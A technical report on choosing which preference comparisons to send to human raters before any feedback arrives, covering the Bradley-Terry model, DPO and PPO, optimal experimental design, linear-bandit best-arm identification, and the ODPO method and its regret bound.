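# Choosing preference data before any human feedback arrives: why guarantees are hard and which relaxations restore them

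## How comparisons are chosen, labelled and turned into a reward

Preference data are records of human judgements about text. A rater reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, then marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and use them to adjust the model after its initial training, in a stage usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Generating responses costs much less than paying people to judge them, so a developer can produce far more pairs than raters will see. Someone has to choose which pairs to send to raters, and in most projects this happens before any judgements have been collected.

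Choosing preference data before any feedback arrives is difficult because the most useful pairs depend on what the raters like, which the feedback is meant to reveal. Statisticians have good methods for problems of this kind, but the best of them choose each question using the previous answers. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) see a strong connection between these methods and the choice of preference data. They note that the missing feedback is an obstacle and write that "one should look for relaxations in order to circumvent this issue", but do not say which relaxations. A relaxation here is a weaker goal, an added assumption or an extra source of information that makes a guarantee provable again. The literature contains at least six candidates, though the grouping into six is this report's own.

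### From a prompt to a label

For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", a developer might sample twelve responses from the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.) The sampling is partly random, so each response is different. Twelve responses make 66 pairs, and each pair together with its prompt is one comparison. A rater's answer to a comparison is its label.

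Doing this for 10,000 prompts gives a pool of 660,000 comparisons that the developer could send out. A budget of 10,000 labels would cover about 1.5% of the pool. These sizes are realistic, since Scheid and colleagues say that the numbers of prompts and labelled pairs are each usually between 1,000 and 100,000, with one to a few dozen responses per prompt.

Developers currently give little thought to which 1.5% to take. Scheid and colleagues describe developers drawing two responses per prompt at random. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes a similar routine, in which the developer generates only a few responses and has raters label either one pair or every pair. Han, Goyal and Ma instead propose generating many more responses than the budget can cover and sending raters only the most informative pairs.

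The way people buy labels is the main reason they don't send one comparison, wait for the answer, and then pick the next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes contracts with outside vendors, weekly batches over about six weeks, and scheduling delays. Han and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that coordinating raters is costly and is easier when the comparisons are ready in advance. Weekly batches would in principle let the answers from one batch inform the next, which is one of the relaxations, but waiting for every single answer is not feasible for a project that needs tens of thousands.

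### From labels to a trained model

The usual account of how raters answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x,y), a number that is higher for better responses, and that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal reward, the rater is equally likely to choose either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change them. We can therefore learn reward differences between responses to the same prompt from the labels, but not absolute rewards.

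There are two common ways to train a language model on these labels. The older one starts by fitting a reward model, a network R that scores a response. The developer adjusts R to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other. The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, typically using proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β on the distance from the reference policy keeps the model from producing degenerate text.

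The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model by means of a small piece of algebra. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy. The policy that best trades reward against the distance penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one labelled comparison:

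−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimizing this loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred response and the other response, each measured relative to the reference policy. The labels are used as before, but the reward is now implicit in the policy.

The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of fourteen existing preference datasets and averaged its scores over eleven benchmarks. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training, so several datasets made the model worse. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data gained 0.7 points on average. Dataset size explains little of the spread, since training on HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons gave an average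 of 58.0 and training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 gave 58.1. But the datasets also differ in where the responses came from and who judged them, so these results are at best indirect evidence that choosing comparisons carefully helps.

### What a label can and cannot reveal

To prove anything about a selection, one needs to assume something about the reward. The standard assumption is that it is linear:

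r(x,y) = ⟨θ*, ψ(x,y)⟩.

Here ψ(x,y) is a list of d numbers, the features of the response, which a developer can get by running the text through a language model with its last layer removed. The reward parameter θ* is an unknown list of d weights, and the reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. This is a strong assumption, since it requires a weighted sum of features fixed in advance to capture everything raters care about. Under this assumption, a comparison reduces to a single vector, the feature difference b = ψ(x,y) − ψ(x,y′), and the rater prefers y with probability σ(⟨θ*, b⟩).

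Counterintuitively, comparing two excellent responses can be nearly worthless. If the responses resemble each other, their feature difference is tiny and the label is close to a coin flip. Scheid and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of three responses, two of which are optimal but lie close together, so the informative duel is the one that includes the third.

Once the labels are in, the developer estimates θ* by maximum likelihood, that is, by finding the θ under which the observed labels are most probable, usually with a small penalty λ‖θ‖²/2 that favours weights near zero. How precise the estimate is depends on the design matrix

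V = λI + Σ b bᵀ,

which adds up the outer product of each chosen feature difference with itself (I is the identity matrix). For any direction b, the quantity √(bᵀV⁻¹b) measures how much uncertainty remains about the reward difference along b. V contains no labels. A developer can compute it before any rater has started work, and all offline methods lean on this.

An example with two features shows what V captures. Suppose the first feature is detail, the second is plain wording, and raters like both, with θ* = (0.6, 0.7). The developer spends 100 labels on pairs in which one response is more detailed by one unit and both are equally plain, so b = (1, 0) every time. The more detailed response has a 65% chance of winning each comparison. If it wins 65 of the 100, the estimate of the first weight is ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62, close to the truth, with a standard error of about 0.21. The labels give no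 information about the second weight, because it is always multiplied by zero in the likelihood, so −0.7 fits them as well as +0.7. The penalty then sets the estimate of that weight to zero.

With λ = 1, the design matrix has 101 and 1 on its diagonal, so the remaining uncertainty is 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 along detail and 1 along plain wording. The developer then chooses between two new responses with features (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.6). Their true rewards are 0.30 and 0.60, but their rewards under the fitted weights (0.62, 0) are 0.31 and 0.19, so the developer picks the first and loses 0.30. Ten thousand more labels of the same kind would not help, because they contain no information about plain wording.

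If the developer had given 50 labels to b = (1, 0) and 50 to b = (0, 1), both diagonal entries would be 51 and the uncertainty would be 0.14 in each direction. The standard error would be about 0.30 on each weight, which is worse than before for detail, but the fitted reward would pick the better of the two new responses about 94% of the time. A direction can also combine features. If the more detailed response is always plainer by the same amount, the labels can be used to estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately.

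*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate in a norm weighted by the covariance of the compared feature differences, so the bound is tight only along directions that the data contain.

The design matrix doesn't account for how much information each label carries. For a yes-or-no label, this is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the chance that the first response wins, and p depends on θ*. This is why the standard error above was 0.21 while the matrix gave 0.10. Scheid and colleagues assume that θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1. Reward differences are then at most 2, so p stays between 0.12 and 0.88 and p(1−p) between about 0.10 and 0.25. Ignoring the factor therefore has a limited effect. With a reward difference of 5, it would fall below 0.01. Han and colleagues cite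 older work on the Bradley-Terry model in which the best set of comparisons depends strongly on the unknown rewards for a similar reason.

### Three things that "offline" can mean

Papers in this area use "offline" for at least three different restrictions, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. Scheid and colleagues remark that the term is not always clear.

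They use it to mean that the developer picks every comparison before seeing any label. The developer can still pay for labels, but can't learn from one answer before choosing the next question. Han and colleagues use the word the same way.

*Q-Probe* (2024), a paper on a lightweight way to raise a language model's reward, uses "offline access" to mean that the labels already exist and nobody can ask for more. A developer with offline access can still select comparisons, but only from those already labelled, and can see the labels while choosing. Han and colleagues mention one such method, which is meant to save computation, and distinguish it from their own problem.

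In most papers about DPO, "offline" refers to the source of the responses. Ivison and colleagues call DPO offline because it trains on a static set of responses, whereas PPO trains on text that the current model has just produced. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction between samples from the model being trained and fixed samples from the reference policy.

In practice, a method can satisfy some of these restrictions and not others. A developer can choose all comparisons before seeing any labels, buy the labels, fit a reward model and then run PPO. This procedure is offline as Scheid and colleagues define the term, but online as Ivison and colleagues define it. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, point out that even DPO can run online if an evaluator is available to judge responses as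 the model produces them. They classify training as online or offline by whether the preference signal is obtained in real time or was stored beforehand, and they treat the origin of the responses as a separate matter.

This report is about offline selection, in which all the comparisons are chosen before any label arrives. The other two restrictions come up again later. Existing labels provide information that makes a relaxation possible, while a lack of fresh responses limits what any selection can achieve.

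### What counts as success

After the labels are in, the developer uses the estimated θ to pick a response for each prompt. The simple regret for that prompt is the reward of the best available response minus the reward of the one picked. Scheid and colleagues take the largest regret over all prompts. The quality of the responses shown to raters does not count, which makes sense because, as they put it, a rater who compares two bad responses comes to no harm. In the example above, the simple regret was 0.30.

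Best-arm identification is the stricter goal of finding the single best option, with high probability, from as few noisy observations as possible. ("Arm" comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines.) If two responses have rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, a method that returns the second has failed at best-arm identification but has a simple regret of only 0.01. Scheid and colleagues reject the stricter goal for language models because, with so many responses, the gap between the best and the next best can be arbitrarily small.

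Coverage is the degree to which the responses in the pool represent those that the target policy, the one that training aims for, would produce. If the reference policy almost never answers the sky question with an analogy, and the target policy often would, the pool may contain no analogy to compare. Scheid and colleagues say their design addresses poor coverage. It does spread labels well over the directions in the pool, but no selection rule can pick a response that isn't in the pool. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) provides some experimental evidence that the source of the responses matters. It reports that DPO-style training on fixed data improves when the data lie closer to what the starting model produces.

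A guarantee here is a bound on the loss as a function of the number of labels. Scheid and colleagues prove that with T labels and d features, the expected simple regret of their method is at most of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for every θ* that satisfies their assumptions. They also prove that no method can beat that order for every θ*. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many labels. The constant in their upper bound is 30, so the result is more useful for predicting how the loss shrinks as labels are added than how large it will be.

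A method is tractable only if someone can both compute the selection and prove the bound. Trying every subset to find the best 10,000 comparisons out of 660,000 is infeasible. The alternative is to optimize a design, a probability distribution over the pool that gives each comparison a share of the budget. Scheid and colleagues use the G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest prediction variance over the pool, and compute it approximately with a standard iterative algorithm. Han and colleagues also optimize over distributions. Their ideal objective is the expected quality of the trained policy, but it depends on the true reward, which nobody knows before the labels arrive, so they derive a surrogate and optimize that instead.

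## What is lost without feedback: finding the best option in a linear model

*Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) studies a simpler problem that lets us calculate the value of feedback. A learner faces K options, each with a known list of d features, x, and a reward ⟨θ*, x⟩ with θ* unknown, as in the previous section. The learner repeatedly picks one option and sees its reward plus random noise, rather than comparing options. The goal, called best-arm identification, is to find the option with the highest reward, with at most a δ chance of naming the wrong one. Scheid and colleagues set that goal aside for language models, but the difficulty they describe is easiest to see here.

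All options in the linear problem share the same θ*, so observing one also gives information about the others. A clearly bad option can therefore be the most useful one to keep observing, whereas someone choosing among unrelated slot machines stops playing a machine once it is clearly bad.

### An allocation that requires the answer

Suppose the learner fixes a sequence of options in advance, observes them all and fits θ by least squares. Let V be the sum of x xᵀ over the observed options, which is the design matrix without its penalty term. For two options with feature difference y, the error in the estimated reward difference is, with high probability, at most

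c · √(yᵀV⁻¹y) · √L,

where c depends on the size of the noise and L grows only logarithmically with the number of observations, the number of options and 1/δ.

The learner can safely name the best option x* once this error is smaller than the reward gap between x* and every rival. To get there fastest, it should divide its observations so that the largest ratio of error to gap is as small as possible. If w(x) is the share of observations that goes to option x, and V_w is the sum of w(x) x xᵀ, the ideal shares minimize

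max over rivals x of (x* − x)ᵀ V_w⁻¹ (x* − x) / Δ(x)²,

where Δ(x) = ⟨θ*, x* − x⟩ is the gap. Soare and colleagues call this the oracle allocation. If H is the smallest value that the expression can take, the oracle needs about c²HL observations.

A learner that doesn't know θ* doesn't know which differences to estimate or how precisely to estimate them, because the formula depends on θ* through both x* and the gaps. Only the differences between x* and the other options matter, since the learner doesn't need to know how two losing options compare. The smaller the gap, the more precisely the learner must estimate the difference. The estimate for a rival that trails by 0.01 must be 200 times as precise as for one that trails by 2, which takes 40,000 times as many observations.

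### Allocations that use only the features

Soare and colleagues offer two substitutes that the learner can compute from the features alone. G-allocation minimizes the largest value of xᵀV⁻¹x over all options x, so that no single reward estimate has a large error. This is the G-optimal criterion that Scheid and colleagues apply to feature differences. XY-allocation instead minimizes the largest value of yᵀV⁻¹y over the differences y between all pairs of options. This suits the task better, because identifying the best option only requires estimating differences in reward.

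Neither criterion depends on the gaps, so the guarantees are calculated as if every gap were as small as the smallest one, Δ_min. G-allocation needs at most about 16c²dL/Δ_min² observations, and XY-allocation at most twice that. Both bounds are also multiplied by an approximation factor, because finding the best whole-number allocation is NP-hard. XY-allocation can still do better despite its larger bound. Soare and colleagues give an example with two options along the same axis in which its error is smaller than G-allocation's by an arbitrarily large factor.

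They also show that H is never more than 4d/Δ_min². G-allocation therefore matches the oracle up to constants in the worst case, where feedback would improve on it by at most a constant factor. A static allocation loses more than that only on problems easier than the worst case.

"Static" here describes only how the learner picks options. Both methods still use the rewards to decide when to stop. A developer who buys 10,000 labels in one order can't use the results to decide when to stop, and can't calculate beforehand whether 10,000 is enough, because the required number depends on the unknown Δ_min.

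### A close contest in ten dimensions

Soare and colleagues test their methods on a problem with d + 1 options. The first d are e₁ to e_d, where eᵢ has a 1 in feature i and 0 everywhere else. The last is cos(ω)e₁ + sin(ω)e₂, which is e₁ rotated by a small angle ω towards e₂. The reward parameter is θ* = 2e₁.

With d = 10 and ω = 0.1, e₁ has reward 2, the near copy has reward 1.990, and the other nine options have reward 0. The only hard comparison is between e₁ and its near copy.

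The near copy's reward is 0.995 times the first weight plus 0.0998 times the second. With a first weight of 2, it would be the best option if the second weight were above 0.1. The learner therefore has to establish that the second weight, which is really 0, is less than 0.1, and it can do this most directly by observing e₂. If the noise has variance 1, the standard error after n observations is 1/√n, which reaches 0.1 at n = 100. So about 100 observations of e₂ are enough to settle the comparison, although e₂ itself has no chance of being the best option. The exact oracle shares give about 105 observations to e₂ and 5 to e₁, and one each is enough for the eight remaining losing options.

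An even spread over e₁ to e₁₀ minimizes both the G and the XY criterion for this set of options. To observe e₂ 100 times this way, the learner needs 1,000 observations in total, and most of the other 900 are wasted. These counts leave out c² and L, which multiply both the oracle's total and the even spread's. The ratio between the two totals grows with the number of features, d. With d = 1,000, the oracle would need roughly 1,100 observations and the even spread 100,000.

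The general bound for G-allocation is far larger than this. Its main term, d/Δ_min², is about 100,000 for d = 10. Because e₁ and its near copy are so similar, most of the error in their estimated rewards cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but the bound does not account for this. A worst-case bound can be a poor estimate of how many observations a particular problem needs.

Soare and colleagues use ω = 0.01 in their simulations, so the same arithmetic gives 10,000 observations of e₂. They vary d from 2 to 10 and average over 100 runs. As the calculation predicts, both static allocations need more observations as d grows, while the oracle needs few or no extra observations.

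Even without feedback, a learner can see the near copy in the features and decide to observe e₂ heavily, but this works only if θ* happens to make that comparison the important one. Suppose instead that θ* is 2 on the first feature and 1.99 on the third. Now e₃ also trails e₁ by only 0.01, and observing e₂ does not help tell them apart. The learner needs about 20,000 observations of e₁ and another 20,000 of e₃. The features are the same as before, so a rule that uses only the features must choose the same allocation for both problems.

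### Letting the rewards redirect the search

XY-Adaptive, the third method of Soare and colleagues, works in phases and uses the observations from earlier phases to choose later ones. Each phase applies XY-allocation to the differences among the options that could still be best, then fits θ and discards every option that another beats by more than the margin of error. The learner may still observe a discarded option if that is informative. In the example, the nine options with reward 0 are discarded early, but most later observations are of e₂, which is one of those nine.

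The error bound above holds only for a sequence of choices fixed in advance. If each choice depends on earlier rewards, the available bound is larger by a factor of √d, so the same guarantee requires d times as many observations, which cancels the gain from adapting. XY-Adaptive avoids this by keeping the allocation fixed within each phase and estimating θ only from that phase's rewards. In the simulations, the version that updated after every reward did no better than the static allocations.

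Up to logarithmic factors and constants, XY-Adaptive needs as many observations as the oracle, or as many as static XY-allocation needs to rule out all differences that do not involve the best option, whichever is larger. The factor d/Δ_min² no longer appears directly in this count.

Perhaps a cleverer method could reach the same economy without learning θ*. Degenne, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits*, rule this out. They consider every method that names the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever θ is. As δ shrinks, the expected number of observations divided by log(1/δ) is at least T*(θ), where

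1/T*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of ½ (θ − θ′)ᵀ V_w (θ − θ′),

and θ′ ranges over all parameters under which a different option is best.

This is a game in which the learner chooses the shares w, and an opponent who sees them picks the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from the true θ using the resulting observations. The learner wants shares that make even this θ′ as easy as possible to distinguish. For a single rival with feature difference y, the opponent does best by shifting θ just far enough that the two options tie, which gives the value ⟨θ, y⟩²/(2yᵀV_w⁻¹y). Inserting this into the formula gives T*(θ) = 2H. The oracle allocation therefore sets the lower bound for every method, and the ideal shares solve a max-min problem that depends on θ.

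For the near-copy problem with d = 2 and ω = 0.1, Degenne and colleagues compute ideal shares of 4.8% for e₁ and 95.2% for e₂, about the same proportions as the 5 and 105 observations above. Both static criteria give 50% to each.

They also construct LinGame, a method that reaches the floor as δ goes to zero. It plays the game round by round with its current estimate in place of θ, so it needs the latest reward before each choice. With δ = 0.01, it used 7,135 observations on average, 72% of them on e₂. This is below the ideal 95% because LinGame starts without knowing θ and has to use some observations to estimate it.

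### Labels that are worth more or less

So far the noise has been the same for every option. The design matrix therefore gave the precision in each direction, and θ* mattered only for deciding which directions need precision. Comparisons take away this convenience. If a comparison has feature difference b, its label carries information

σ′(⟨θ*, b⟩) · b bᵀ, where σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

The factor σ′ is the p(1 − p) of the previous section. It is 0.25 when the two responses have equal reward and about 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4, a gap at which raters pick the better response 98% of the time. For feature differences of the same length, about 14 labels at a gap of 4 are as informative as one label at a gap of 0. The gap depends on θ*, so even a developer who only wants to estimate θ* well, and doesn't need to find the best option, can't calculate the ideal design without already knowing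 θ*.

A case with one feature shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the feature has weight θ and the two responses in each comparison differ by s in that feature. The information per label is s²σ′(sθ). It rises with s at first, because a larger difference makes the effect of the weight easier to see, and then falls, because the rater's answer becomes predictable. The maximum is at sθ ≈ 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. The best difference is therefore about 2.4 if the weight is 1, and about 0.6 if the weight is 4. A developer who plans for a weight of 1 when it is actually 4 gets about one seventieth of the achievable information from each label.

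Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is the best one for a particular value of the unknown parameters. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2008) shows that the structure of locally optimal designs for comparisons changes substantially with those parameters, and solves the case of three options completely. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Saturated Optimal Designs for the Bradley–Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) extends the analysis to more options and gives conditions under which the best design compares only neighbours in the ranking. Both papers use D-optimality, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for all the rewards.

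When three options have equal rewards, the D-optimal design gives each of the three pairs a third of the labels. When the rewards are evenly spaced and neighbours differ by more than about 1.06, the condition of Kahle and colleagues implies that the D-optimal design uses half the labels for comparing the top two options, half for comparing the bottom two, and none for comparing the best with the worst. Choosing which pair to leave out therefore requires knowing which option is in the middle.

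With three options, an equal split across the pairs wastes at most a third of the labels here, however far apart the rewards are. With twelve options, only 11 of the 66 pairs are neighbours, so an equal split can waste up to five sixths of the labels. The waste approaches that limit only if the rewards are so far apart that raters almost always agree, which is unlikely for twelve responses sampled from one model.

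According to Großmann, Holling and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Efficient Designs for Choices Between Two Options*, researchers often derive designs for two-option choices by setting all parameters to zero. This assumes the problem away, because every gap is then zero, every label has the same factor of 0.25, and the best designs for the linear problem are also best for comparisons. Using the plain design matrix V amounts to the same assumption.

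Another option is to choose pairs whose two members are about equally attractive, a property called utility balance. *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models with One Unrestricted Quantitative Factor* finds optimal designs that are close to balanced when one numerical attribute can vary without limit. But we can build balanced pairs only if we already have a fair idea of the rewards.

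Leaving out σ′ causes only a tolerable error if the gaps are as small as Scheid and colleagues assume, but real preference data may not satisfy that assumption. If some pairs in the pool compare a fluent answer with gibberish, their labels provide almost no information, but V still gives them full weight.

### Adapting to features and adapting to labels

Much of the literature calls any method that chooses comparisons one after another "adaptive." This is misleading for offline selection, because some of these methods never use labels.

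Take a rule that Scheid and colleagues describe as a common strategy for exploration. At each step it picks the pair of responses a and a′ with the largest value of

‖a − a′‖ measured in V⁻¹, that is, √((a − a′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − a′)),

adds the outer product of their feature difference to V, and repeats. In the earlier example with detail and plain wording, V starts as the identity matrix, and the uncertainty is 1 in both directions. After the rule picks one comparison on detail, the uncertainty there falls to 0.71, so the next pick is a comparison on plain wording. The rule keeps alternating and arrives at the even split of labels that worked well there. Each choice depends on the choices before it, but only through their features. A developer can run all 10,000 steps in advance and send raters the finished list.

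The rule does require the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues also consider a setting where prompts arrive one at a time and the method must choose a pair before seeing the next prompt. They prove that for some sequences of prompts, every method has constant regret, however many labels it collects. This failure comes from missing features, so a developer who has generated all the responses beforehand does not face it.

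XY-Adaptive uses its estimate of θ to discard options that another option beats. Without rewards there is no estimate, so it cannot discard options this way. Weighting comparisons by σ′ and stopping once the answer is clear also require an estimate.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give an algorithm for language models that does use the labels. In each round, Active Preference Optimization (APO) fits θ to the labels collected so far. It then builds the matrix

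H = λI + Σ σ′(⟨θ̂, b⟩) b bᵀ

over past comparisons, where θ̂ is the current estimate. For each prompt it finds the pair of responses with the largest uncertainty measured in H⁻¹, sends raters the most uncertain pair over all prompts, and waits for the label. At the end it averages the estimates from all rounds and picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. If one replaced σ′ by a constant, what remained would be the label-free rule above, up to scaling.

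Das and colleagues prove that the largest reward loss over all prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T labels, up to logarithmic factors. The offline guarantee of Scheid and colleagues has the same power of T, so feedback does not improve the rate in these worst-case bounds. The improvement that Das and colleagues claim is in the dependence on κ, a number that measures how flat the logistic function gets over the possible reward gaps and can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Their loss bound for APO contains √κ, while the bound for an earlier online method contains κ.

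Das and colleagues also show that the usual practice of drawing prompts at random can fail. Their construction has N prompts with two responses each. The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one odd prompt, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The reward parameter is α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 for every prompt. If the developer draws far fewer than N prompts at random, the odd one is probably not among them. They set α = 2 log(N − 1), large enough that all the labels probably favour the first response. The fitted parameter is then (α, 0), which favours the wrong response for the odd prompt, at a loss of α/2. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of this failure is about 98%.

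Das and colleagues conclude that algorithms must collect data adaptively. Their construction supports this only in the weaker sense, where each choice depends on earlier choices but not on their labels. The odd prompt has distinctive features, so the label-free rule finds it quickly. With λ = 1, after one comparison with feature difference (1, 0), the squared uncertainty is 0.5 for every ordinary prompt and 0.875 for the odd one, so the odd prompt is the second pick at the latest. The result is an argument against random sampling, not against well-designed offline selection.

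They report experiments in which a batch version of APO clearly outperforms random sampling, with GPT-2 on film reviews and with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma on Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison with random sampling also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the features and how much from the labels. Measuring that would require comparing APO with the same algorithm with σ′ held constant.

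Scheid and colleagues object that APO and similar methods assume feedback during selection, which they call unrealistic given how labelling works. They say their own procedure selects optimally without feedback. Their proof concerns the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so it doesn't rule out a loss on easier problems. When they link their method to the work of Soare and colleagues and Degenne and colleagues, they write that "one should look for relaxations", but don't name any there.

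## A fixed design that guards against every possible reward

The previous section's oracle allocation depends on θ* because identifying the best option requires distinguishing it from every close alternative. Achieving small simple regret does not require this. In the ten-dimensional example, the near copy's reward is only 0.01 lower than e₁'s, so a developer who can accept a loss of 0.05 never needs to tell the two apart. It is enough to estimate every reward difference with the same modest precision, and the developer can work out how to do that from the features alone.

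Scheid and colleagues pursue this goal with ODPO (Optimal Design for Policy Optimization). It keeps the regret small for the worst possible θ* and does not try to do especially well for the actual one. ODPO selects comparisons and fits a reward; despite its name, it is not a variant of DPO. The developer can then train on the same labels with either DPO or PPO.

### Computing the design

Take the pool from the first section, with 10,000 prompts and twelve responses to each. The developer computes the d features of every response and subtracts them pairwise within each prompt, which gives 660,000 feature differences b. A design π gives each of them a share π(b) of the budget. The design matrix per label is V(π) = Σ π(b) b bᵀ, and the G-optimal design minimizes

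g(π) = max over b of bᵀV(π)⁻¹b.

Minimizing a maximum over 660,000 terms looks awkward, but Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that there is an easier way. If the feature differences span all d dimensions, the following conditions on π are equivalent:

- π minimizes g(π).
- π maximizes log det V(π), the logarithm of the determinant of the design matrix.
- g(π) = d.

They also proved that some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 comparisons, however large the pool is.

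For any design, the average of bᵀV(π)⁻¹b, weighted by the shares, equals the trace of V(π)⁻¹V(π), which is d. The maximum can't be below the average, so g(π) is at least d. bᵀV(π)⁻¹b is also the rate at which log det V(π) rises as b receives more of the budget. If it were above d for some comparison, shifting labels towards that comparison would increase log det V(π). When π maximizes log det V(π), no such shift is possible, so g(π) is exactly d.

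The theorem replaces the awkward problem with a smooth one that does not involve θ*. It also gives the optimal value of g in advance, so anyone can check how far a design is from the best one.

ODPO solves the smooth problem with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm finds the comparison with the largest bᵀV(π)⁻¹b, scales down all the shares, and gives the freed budget to that comparison. The step size is the one that increases log det V(π) the most. The algorithm stops once g is close enough to d.

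Suppose the pool contains only three feature differences, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If each gets a third of the labels, bᵀV(π)⁻¹b is 2.5 for the first two and 1 for the mixed one. The smallest achievable maximum is 2, so the equal split needs at most 25% more labels than the optimal design for the same precision. Frank-Wolfe first moves a sixth of the budget to (1, 0), then about a quarter to (0, 1), which reduces the mixed comparison's share from 33% to 28% and then to 21%. Further steps approach the optimal design, which splits all the labels evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

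Once the design is ready, the developer multiplies each share by the budget T, rounds up to a whole number, and sends each comparison to raters that many times. When the labels come back, the developer fits θ once by maximum likelihood. If the estimate is longer than 1, ODPO replaces it with a nearby one of length at most 1. For each prompt, the developer then picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

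### Rounding and repetition

In optimization, "relaxation" also means dropping a constraint that makes a problem hard to solve. ODPO is a relaxation in this sense too, because it drops the requirement that every comparison get a whole number of labels. This makes the problem concave, so every local maximum is also a global maximum and a sequence of small improvements leads to one. But the solution may assign a fractional number of labels, such as 3.4, to a comparison.

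Rounding up adds at most one label for each comparison in the design. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, bound the total at d(d+1)/2 extra labels, because some optimal design uses no more than that many comparisons. For d = 100 this is 5,050 labels, which is negligible for a budget of a million but about half of a budget of 10,000.

A developer who followed ODPO exactly could overshoot by much more. The pseudocode starts Frank-Wolfe from the uniform design, and each step shrinks the shares of unhelpful comparisons but normally doesn't set them to zero. Rounding up would then give every comparison in the pool at least one label, or 660,000 in total. The developer can easily avoid this by starting from a few comparisons that span the d dimensions, since each step adds at most one more, or by deleting the tiny shares before rounding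 and checking that g is still close to d. Mukherjee and colleagues instead draw comparisons at random according to their shares, which keeps the total fixed but lets the mix vary by chance.

The design also repeats the same comparisons many times. With d = 100 and a million labels, a design with 5,050 comparisons collects an average of about 200 labels for each. This is efficient if the Bradley-Terry model and the linear reward are both correct, because repeated labels of a pair are then independent samples with the same probabilities. But a rater who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer, so the developer needs many raters for each comparison, and their disagreements may come from different tastes rather than noise. And if the reward is not quite linear in the features, labels on 5,050 comparisons may not reveal where the model fails on the other 655,000.

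### The regret bound

Let a* be the feature vector of the best response to some prompt and â that of the response the developer picks. The developer picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so ⟨θ̂, â⟩ ≥ ⟨θ̂, a*⟩. The regret ⟨θ*, a* − â⟩ is therefore at most

⟨θ* − θ̂, a* − â⟩ ≤ ‖θ* − θ̂‖_V · ‖a* − â‖_{V⁻¹},

where ‖x‖_M means √(xᵀMx) and V is the design matrix of all the purchased labels. The first factor is the error in the fitted parameter. The second is the remaining uncertainty about the reward difference between the two responses.

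Nobody knows the responses a* and â in advance, since they depend on θ* and on the labels. But both answer the same prompt, so their difference is one of the b in the pool, and the design makes the uncertainty small for every such b. If g is within a factor 1 + ε of its optimum, the second factor is at most √((1+ε)d/T).

Scheid and colleagues bound the first factor for all values of θ* at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

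20 · [√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(λ^(1−1/d) + 4T/(dλ^(1/d)))) + √λ],

where λ is the strength of the penalty in the fit. This grows like √d, up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying it by √(d/T) gives regret of order d/√T. With λ = 1/d and ε = 1/2, their bound on the expected regret is

30 · (d+2)/√T · √log((4T+1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T.

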